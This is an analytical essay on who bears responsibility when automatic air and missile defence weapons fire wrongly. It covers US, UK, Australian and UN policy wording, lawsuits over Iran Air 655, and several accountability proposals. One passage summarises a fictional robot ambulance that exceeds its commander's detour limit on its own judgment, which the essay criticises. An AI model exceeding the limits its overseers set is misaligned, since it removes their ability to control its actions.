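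Horowitz wants officials to stop saying that humans are in, on or out of the loop, and to speak of human responsibility for the use of force, because "the loop" suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles often lack. The United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" for the same reason. A pilot may be unable to recall an air-to-air missile after launch, whether its seeker uses AI or older radar guidance, but the pilot still chose to launch it.

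This comes close to declared autonomy and is more accurate than talk of a loop. But Horowitz's assurance that a human is always responsible refers only to whoever authorized the force, and the decisive mistake may have been a classification rule that someone else wrote years earlier.

Other officials still use the older language. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without further operator involvement. The official's statement could be true only if being in the loop includes having switched the weapon on. By that standard, a sailor who activated a Phalanx and then left the room would still be in the loop.

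This is the clearest example of an official overstating what a rule requires. The American official said a published document contained a requirement that is not in it, whereas Lord Astor's 2014 assurance about Phalanx at least described a formal authorization step.

The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That may be right legally, but together the two statements suggest that an operator oversaw every shot and should answer for it. If a Phalanx in automatic mode hits an airliner, people who believed them will blame the operator first, as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts.

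### The overdue rewrite

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. No new version had been reported by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force, although the Pentagon may have issued a revision that went unreported.

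Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a modest update, arguing that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For rapid defence, though, the definition of autonomy is already fairly clear. "Appropriate" judgment and "unacceptable" damage are harder terms because both can hide how little an operator can do.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what considerations were guiding the revision. He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Gallego fears that taking humans out of decisions to kill will make killing, and so going to war, easier. That worry applies more to attack drones than to missile defence.

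The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, and neither document defines it. It's also unclear whether the clause would change anything for Phalanx, because shooting down an incoming missile may not count as a planned attack.

A provision that could matter more would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. If the reports included shots that crews stopped as well as wrong shots that went ahead, they would begin to fill the biggest gap in the record of these weapons. NOTUS reported that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. Its wording could still change, and it will not bind the Pentagon unless both chambers agree on a text and it becomes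 law.

Horowitz told NOTUS that the possible revision was not a great worry because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Horowitz still supported a law making human decisions central to the use of force. Such a law would be harder for a later administration to rewrite than a directive, but it would still allow nominal vetoes if "human decision" could mean switching on the automatic mode.

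### British, Australian and UN wording

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. The second option describes an Auto-Special rule almost exactly. The British policy therefore requires little more than the American one, but its wording makes it clearer that nobody has to approve each shot.

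In a 2019 paper for UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Australia described control as a sequence that runs from legal review and design through testing, training and rules for use to evaluation afterwards. This realistically describes how people control an Aegis ship, but it also raises the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

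The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its meetings decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting common language on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This included weapons whose target parameters were set in advance and weapons used only against objects. Phalanx in automatic mode would fit the definition, though the draft left room to exclude certain systems later.

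The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States would have to provide it partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. They would also have to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft did not require human approval for each shot. Under the draft, people and states remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

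The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report did not keep all of the December wording. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. The chair's summary still listed a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on accountability.

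Governments do not agree on what that requirement means. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide how to exercise human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that its references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Under readings like these, a state could count either a sailor's approval of each shot or a rule the captain set that morning as human control.

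The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The United States had proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). The compromise allows either binding or optional rules. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross committee, told NPR that under existing law the commander "remains accountable" and a machine cannot be. This principle is right, but victims also need a court or agency that will act on it.

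### The suit over Iran Air 655

Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and several companies that helped build Aegis. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The lower court had dismissed the suit as a political question unsuitable for judges. The appeals court disagreed, holding that courts can hear claims for damages over military operations, but it still ruled against the families. Americans and foreigners can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it, and the Federal Tort Claims Act makes an exception for the military's combatant activities "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court found that the exception also covers organized hostilities on a significant scale, such as the naval clashes in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988.

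The court held that it did not matter whether the crew had chosen the target carefully or carelessly, or whether the missile was "smart" or dumb, because the exception depends on the kind of activity, and this was combat. So it would have made no difference to the families' claim whether the ship's weapons needed the crew's consent to fire or would fire unless the crew stopped them, or whether the crew's veto was nominal.

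The judges gave three reasons for reading the exception this way. Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits while making decisions in battle. War has many innocent victims, and it would be odd to compensate only the few hurt by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish their own servicemembers through damages.

The families also argued that Aegis had a defective design. The court dismissed this claim against the companies too, because imposing a duty of care on the manufacturer would restore the duty that the exception was meant to remove. This part of the decision is the most awkward for supporters of declared autonomy, who want responsibility to move from operators to designers, because *Koohi* also protects designers from victims' claims when the weapon is used in combat.

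Judges, not Congress, extended the combat exception to contractors, so its reach can change. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Hencely v. Fluor*, a wounded soldier's suit against a company that allegedly violated its contract and military instructions at a base in Afghanistan. A manufacturer whose weapon did what the Navy ordered has a stronger claim to protection than Fluor does.

Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), American servicemembers and their families also cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from military service. That rule would bar a suit by the family of Lieutenant White, the pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, no matter how badly the Army had designed the launch procedure.

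### When the manufacturer is protected

Outside combat, a manufacturer can still rely on the *government contractor defence*. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), six days before Vincennes fired. A Marine co-pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets these conditions:

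1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the government chose the design, perhaps accepting some danger in return for better performance, and juries should not second-guess that choice in suits against its supplier. Without the third condition, a company might gain by keeping quiet about a fault. A manufacturer that knows its air defence software confuses descending jets with missiles therefore has a strong reason to tell the Navy. Once it does, responsibility for accepting the fault shifts towards the officials who approved the design.

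In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), an appeals court had to decide what counts as government approval of a design. Five Navy divers had died in a submarine's diving chamber, and the manufacturer cited Navy signatures on its drawings in its defense. The court held that a "rubber stamp" was not approval and that the government had to have substantively reviewed the design and exercised its own discretion.

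The court looked at what the reviewing engineers had done, not just whether they had signed. The same distinction separates a real veto from a nominal one. An inquiry into a wrong shot could also look beyond an operator's button press to what the operator had done.

The defence may also weaken as weapons use criteria learned from data. If the Navy specifies only that a classifier must be right 99.8 percent of the time, and the company chooses the training data and the model, it is less clear that the Navy approved "reasonably precise specifications" for the feature that failed. This is an inference from the test, not a settled rule. A weaker defence would matter most for accidents in peacetime or training exercises, since the broader combat exception applies in battle.

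### State responsibility and war torts

Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This avoids much of the difficulty of identifying which person is responsible. Firing a missile from a US warship is an act of the United States, whichever firing mode the ship is using.

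The claimant must still show that the act broke an international obligation, and states disagree about when an honest targeting mistake breaks one. International courts can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction, and the victims depend on their own government to bring it.

Iran took the Vincennes case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled. Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. It did not admit legal liability, and no court decided who was responsible.

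Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues for closing this gap with *war torts*. In a 2016 article of that name, Crootof points out that war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, but an autonomous weapon could commit what would otherwise be a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposes borrowing the distinction between crimes and torts from domestic law. Prosecutors would still pursue people who commit war crimes, and states would pay for the harm their weapons cause, even if no individual was guilty. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, whether or not autonomous weapons were involved.

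This addresses most of the reasons given in *Koohi*. The state would pay, so a sailor would have little reason to hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. The 2022 version would also cover civilians harmed by lawful attacks, so it would not single out victims of negligence. It would not punish any servicemember either.

Whether it would make states more careful depends on how much they would have to pay. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 0.2 percent of a weapon's proposed shots are wrong and that each wrong shot kills 200 people. At the higher Iran Air rate of $300,000 a person, the expected compensation is 0.002 × 200 × $300,000 = $120,000 per engagement. A Standard Missile costs well over a million dollars. A navy already willing to spend that much on a missile would hardly notice another $120,000, so the payments would have to be many times higher to change how it tests its software or writes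 its firing rules.

War torts would also face objections from the states that would have to pay. The governments that resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva are unlikely to agree to liability without fault, especially for lawful attacks. State compensation also would not identify who set the missile criteria too broadly, so the families could be compensated and still know only the operator's name.

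## Proposals for making responsibility explicit

Several writers propose naming the people responsible for the decisions behind a shot, such as the choice of firing rules, before anyone switches the weapon on. Others would guarantee the operator more time or require a human to step in at more points.

### Signing before the weapon operates

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, a document in which a commander sets out how an autonomous weapon may behave. The commander also accepts responsibility for what it does, before it operates too fast or too far away for anyone to intervene. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide.

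For a fast weapon, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, who would slow simulated engagements down until the commander could think through each decision. The resulting directive would have nine parts. Eight would cover the weapon, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the applicable law, safety, the recovery of damaged equipment, record-keeping, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The remaining part would make the manufacturer responsible for functions it designed and the commander responsible for behaviour the commander authorised.

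The signature makes the commander responsible only if they were properly informed. In Devitt's view, someone given partial information to suit another person's agenda could not be morally responsible for what followed. This condition makes the directive more defensible than a blank cheque, which philosophers have criticised on the grounds that nobody can take on blame for the unforeseeable.

The medical comparison also shows the idea's weakest point. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways the conversation didn't cover. War is at least as hard to plan for. If five conditions, such as weather and civil traffic, can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, and going through them at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. Devitt replies that designers can restrict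 a weapon to a few functions, which they can't do with a patient. Three conditions with three values each give only 27 combinations, which the commander could go through in an afternoon. The directive therefore suits a gun that only shoots at mortar rounds much better than it suits a drone searching a city.

Devitt also suggests that a higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for every lower-level directive but would need only a summary understanding of each weapon. This could leave ultimate responsibility with the person who knows least about how the weapon fails.

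In their chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would give the machine more freedom. Their model is *mission command*, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. A commander would give a machine the same kind of order, within limits that testers had certified. Accountability would then depend more on the controls and norms of the whole military unit and less on whether one person could override the machine.

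Their main example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when it is already under way.

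That behaviour is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon. A commander can approve a detour after it has begun because the vehicle can still turn back, but approving a shot after it has been fired changes nothing. The proposal's weakest point is that the machine must judge when the purpose of an order justifies exceeding the order's limits. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of its orders. Making the unit accountable brings back the problem of many hands, unless someone in the unit signs for each limit.

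### Responsibility for design and purchase

A commander can't sensibly sign for a weapon that its builders don't understand. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, therefore wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop. The paper points out that a human counts as in the loop whether awake or asleep at the switch. It quotes a former C-RAM operator as saying that the operator "just presses the button" authorising the weapon to track and destroy a projectile.

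DiNapoli would instead ask whether people can understand and shape what the whole system does. They can design and test it, operate it, or supervise it and correct it after seeing results. If they have less control in one role, they need more in the others. A C-RAM gun that fires without approval could still be under meaningful human control if engineers had tested its software thoroughly enough.

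Looking at the whole process also makes design faults harder to ignore. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Yet two years after the collision, reporters found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or introduced the system.

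To show how responsibility would rest with whoever had control, DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends an AI-enabled drone to strike a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat. The drone kills a civilian. If several men in the area fitted the description, or the real target had no hat, the commander and intelligence staff are responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its operators may be at fault.

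This is a useful way to sort failures, but DiNapoli concedes that it may be hard to apply without good records. A more serious weakness is that DiNapoli criticises the loop for setting no minimum quality of human involvement but sets none for the alternative. Nobody can say how many hours of testing make up for an operator having only two seconds to decide. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks a target.

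In its April 2026 report, *Hands on the Trigger*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require certification before a contract is awarded, so that the designer's share of the work is visible before the government pays for it. An AI system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. The developer would also have to supply a *model card*, a standard document listing the system's training data and their gaps, the conditions in which testers validated it, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded.

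ARI's example of why this matters is Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in images. Its software had been trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use until satellite images of Ukraine were added to the training data. Users could have learned of that gap beforehand from a model card.

The proposal's weakest point is that it doesn't name a certifying body or set a pass mark. A company could disclose a high error rate and still win the contract if an official decided to accept it. The decision could at least be traced to that official, but the disclosure could also strengthen the company's legal immunity. Certification before purchase is also weak evidence of how the software will perform after several years of updates.

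A law that certifies only AI systems might not cover the weapons in this dispute. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that close-in guns such as Phalanx date from the 1970s and need no AI. Operators set limits on a target's speed and angle of approach, and the gun fires at anything within those limits, including friendly objects. To cover such guns, which can fire by themselves, Congress would have to define the category by what a weapon does.

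### A five-second minimum

ARI also wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the shot. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik explains in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that the rule would apply by default to decisions about people or "platforms", such as vehicles and ships, when time is not critical.

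The rule would exclude C-RAM and active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which destroy rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles. Viteznik argues that physics sets the time available in these cases and that the target is a projectile already in flight. The rule would also exclude other interceptions of incoming weapons, so it would hardly affect rapid missile defence.

The exclusion also relies on the machine to label its target correctly, so it would probably have covered both of Patriot's mistaken shots at friendly aircraft in 2003.

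Five seconds lies between a lower and an upper limit. Viteznik takes the lower limit from research on drivers who take over from automated cars. On this reading, people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse.

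The driving research doesn't fit that number well. ARI relies on a laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017). According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, participants watched road videos of different lengths and then reconstructed the traffic. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. Other researchers found that drivers took about 8 seconds to notice developing hazards and about 12 to feel safe enough to take over. In a more recent simulator experiment, *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to regain control.

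People can react much faster when the right response is obvious. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 31 drivers faced a car that suddenly steered across the centre line. On average, their hands began to move 0.37 seconds after it crossed. So five seconds is plenty of time to press a stop button when an alarm signals a friendly aircraft, but probably too short to work out from an unfamiliar display that the machine's label is wrong.

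Trained air defence crews might need less time than these drivers, because they know their displays and may have been watching a track for minutes before the recommendation appears. They might also need much more, because a driver can look at the road, whereas an operator who doubts a label may have to query the aircraft again or call another unit. We can't tell from the driving studies which effect is larger. A military could find out by replaying recorded engagements to qualified crews, giving them 3, 5, 10 or 20 seconds to decide, and counting how many correct and mistaken shots they stop.

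The upper limit has even weaker support. A delayed position update leaves an operator with old information, but an operator who pauses for ten seconds while the radar keeps updating receives new information, which might improve identification. The research therefore doesn't show that a ten-second pause makes identification worse. The better argument against a long pause is that the missile keeps approaching in the meantime.

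Viteznik's main military example is also doubtful. She writes that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British inquiry found that the crew fired even though they had about one minute to decide, 12 times the proposed minimum.

Even where the rule applied, it would not ensure that an operator spent the five seconds considering the recommendation. If four recommendations appeared together, their five-second periods would run simultaneously, leaving one operator an average of 1.25 seconds for each. This is the proposal's weakest point, because a military could comply fully and still have a veto in name only.

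### Mandatory checks at chosen points

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes keeping humans inside the process while it runs. Annett and Giordano work at the National Defense University, a US military university, but the views are their own. Their model, SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control), would require a human check whenever a situation crossed a defined escalation threshold. It would also require outputs that people can understand and decision logs that others can audit.

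They worry that AI removes the friction that used to make commanders pause. They describe five levels of autonomy, from software that only gives advice to systems that act by themselves in complex environments. They think risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short.

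Annett and Giordano's model doesn't settle whether risk or urgency takes priority when a case involves both, such as a possible airliner in the path of a possible missile. It also leaves others to set the thresholds. A check could sensibly come when a crew switches from approving each shot to automatic fire, because someone can usually make that decision before the next round arrives. Checking each incoming round would bring back the nominal veto. Annett and Giordano count authority exercised through design as human involvement, so their model is closer to DiNapoli's than its emphasis on the loop suggests.

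### A record for one C-RAM battery

A hypothetical C-RAM battery protects a base from mortar fire. Civil aircraft approach a nearby airport along a path east of the base, and air traffic control sends the battery their positions. The five-second rule would not apply, but each of the other proposals can contribute to a short responsibility record. Devitt's directive provides the commander's signature, ARI's certification provides the designer's, and Annett and Giordano's model provides the log. All figures here are invented.

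| Part of the record | Entry | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer certifies | The software recognises rockets, shells and mortar rounds within a stated error rate, and blocks fire outside the set sector. Tests did not cover gliders or small drones. | Manufacturer's chief engineer and the government's test director |
| What the commander authorises | Automatic fire at those three target types, to the west only, for 12 hours | Battery commander |
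| What the rules of engagement forbid | Any fire to the east, any deliberate shot at an aircraft, and automatic fire when aircraft positions are more than 5 seconds old | Senior commander who issues the rules |
| What the operator can still stop | The operator can block the gun when an aircraft comes within 2 km of the firing sector, or halt a burst. The operator does not have to judge each round. | Operator on watch |
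| What the system logs | Tracks, labels, shots, blocked shots, warnings, aircraft positions, firing mode, software version and the operator's actions | Battery's systems officer |

The base commander signs once more to confirm that the entries are consistent. Any software update suspends permission for automatic fire until the engineer and test director sign again. Unlike the vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story, the gun may never exceed its limits, even when doing so seems to serve the mission's purpose.

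The 2 km buffer gives the operator a usable veto. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second takes about 29 seconds to cross it, which is enough time to see a warning and block the gun. The operator only has to decide whether an aircraft is getting too close, not whether a falling object is a mortar round. But if aircraft enter the buffer six times a day and each entry blocks the gun for two minutes, the base goes without the gun for 12 minutes a day, and someone has to be responsible for that gap too.

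DiNapoli's method of sorting failures by their cause gives the last part of the record.

| Failure | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The software labels an aircraft as a mortar round in conditions the tests covered | Chief engineer for the design, test director for accepting it |
| The authorised sector overlaps the flight path | Battery commander |
| The rules set too loose a limit on the age of aircraft positions | Senior commander |
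| The operator has 29 seconds of clear warning and does nothing | Operator |
| Nobody taught the operator what the warning means | Officer in charge of training |
| A round kills people on the base while the gun is blocked | Base commander if the buffer was too wide, operator if the aircraft had already left |
| The log is missing or incomplete | Systems officer |

### If the battery hits an aircraft

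Suppose an airliner turns west to avoid a storm during a mortar attack. The warning appears two seconds before the gun opens fire, and the operator presses the stop button one second too late. The gun fires at a real mortar round, and some of its bullets hit the airliner beyond it.

Without the record, investigators would find a working stop button and an operator who used it late. With the record, they would begin with the late warning, because the operator had agreed to act on a warning of about 29 seconds and received only two seconds.

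The log might show that the airliner's position was 40 seconds old. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft could have been 2.8 km from its position on the screen, which is more than the buffer. The rules forbade automatic fire on information that old. If the battery commander had overridden that limit, the commander would be responsible. If the software should have blocked the gun and failed to, the chief engineer and test director would be responsible. The signatures would not by themselves allow the victims' families to sue any of them in an American court, but the families would learn who had made each decision.

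Some failures would still be assigned to no one. For example, the position data might have looked current because an air traffic controller had not entered the airliner's turn. Controllers are outside the military chain of command, and none of them signed the record. The base commander could fill this gap by signing an agreement with the airport that names who must report diversions, and should shrink the firing sector if the airport won't sign.

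Another gap could arise when two pieces of equipment each work as specified but are too slow together. The radar might take three seconds to confirm a change of course, and the air traffic link four seconds to pass it on. Each delay would be within its own limit, but the total of seven seconds would exceed the five that the rules allow. The base commander signed for how the parts fit together, but might have had no realistic way to find this fault. Only a test of the whole battery beside a working airport would be likely to reveal it, and the record doesn't assign that test to anyone.

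The hardest case is an error that someone knowingly accepted. The test director may have approved a system that mislabels one track in 100,000, on good evidence that no available system did better, and the aircraft may have been one of the mislabeled tracks. If everyone else also did what they had signed for, nobody is to blame, though the test director still owes the families an explanation.
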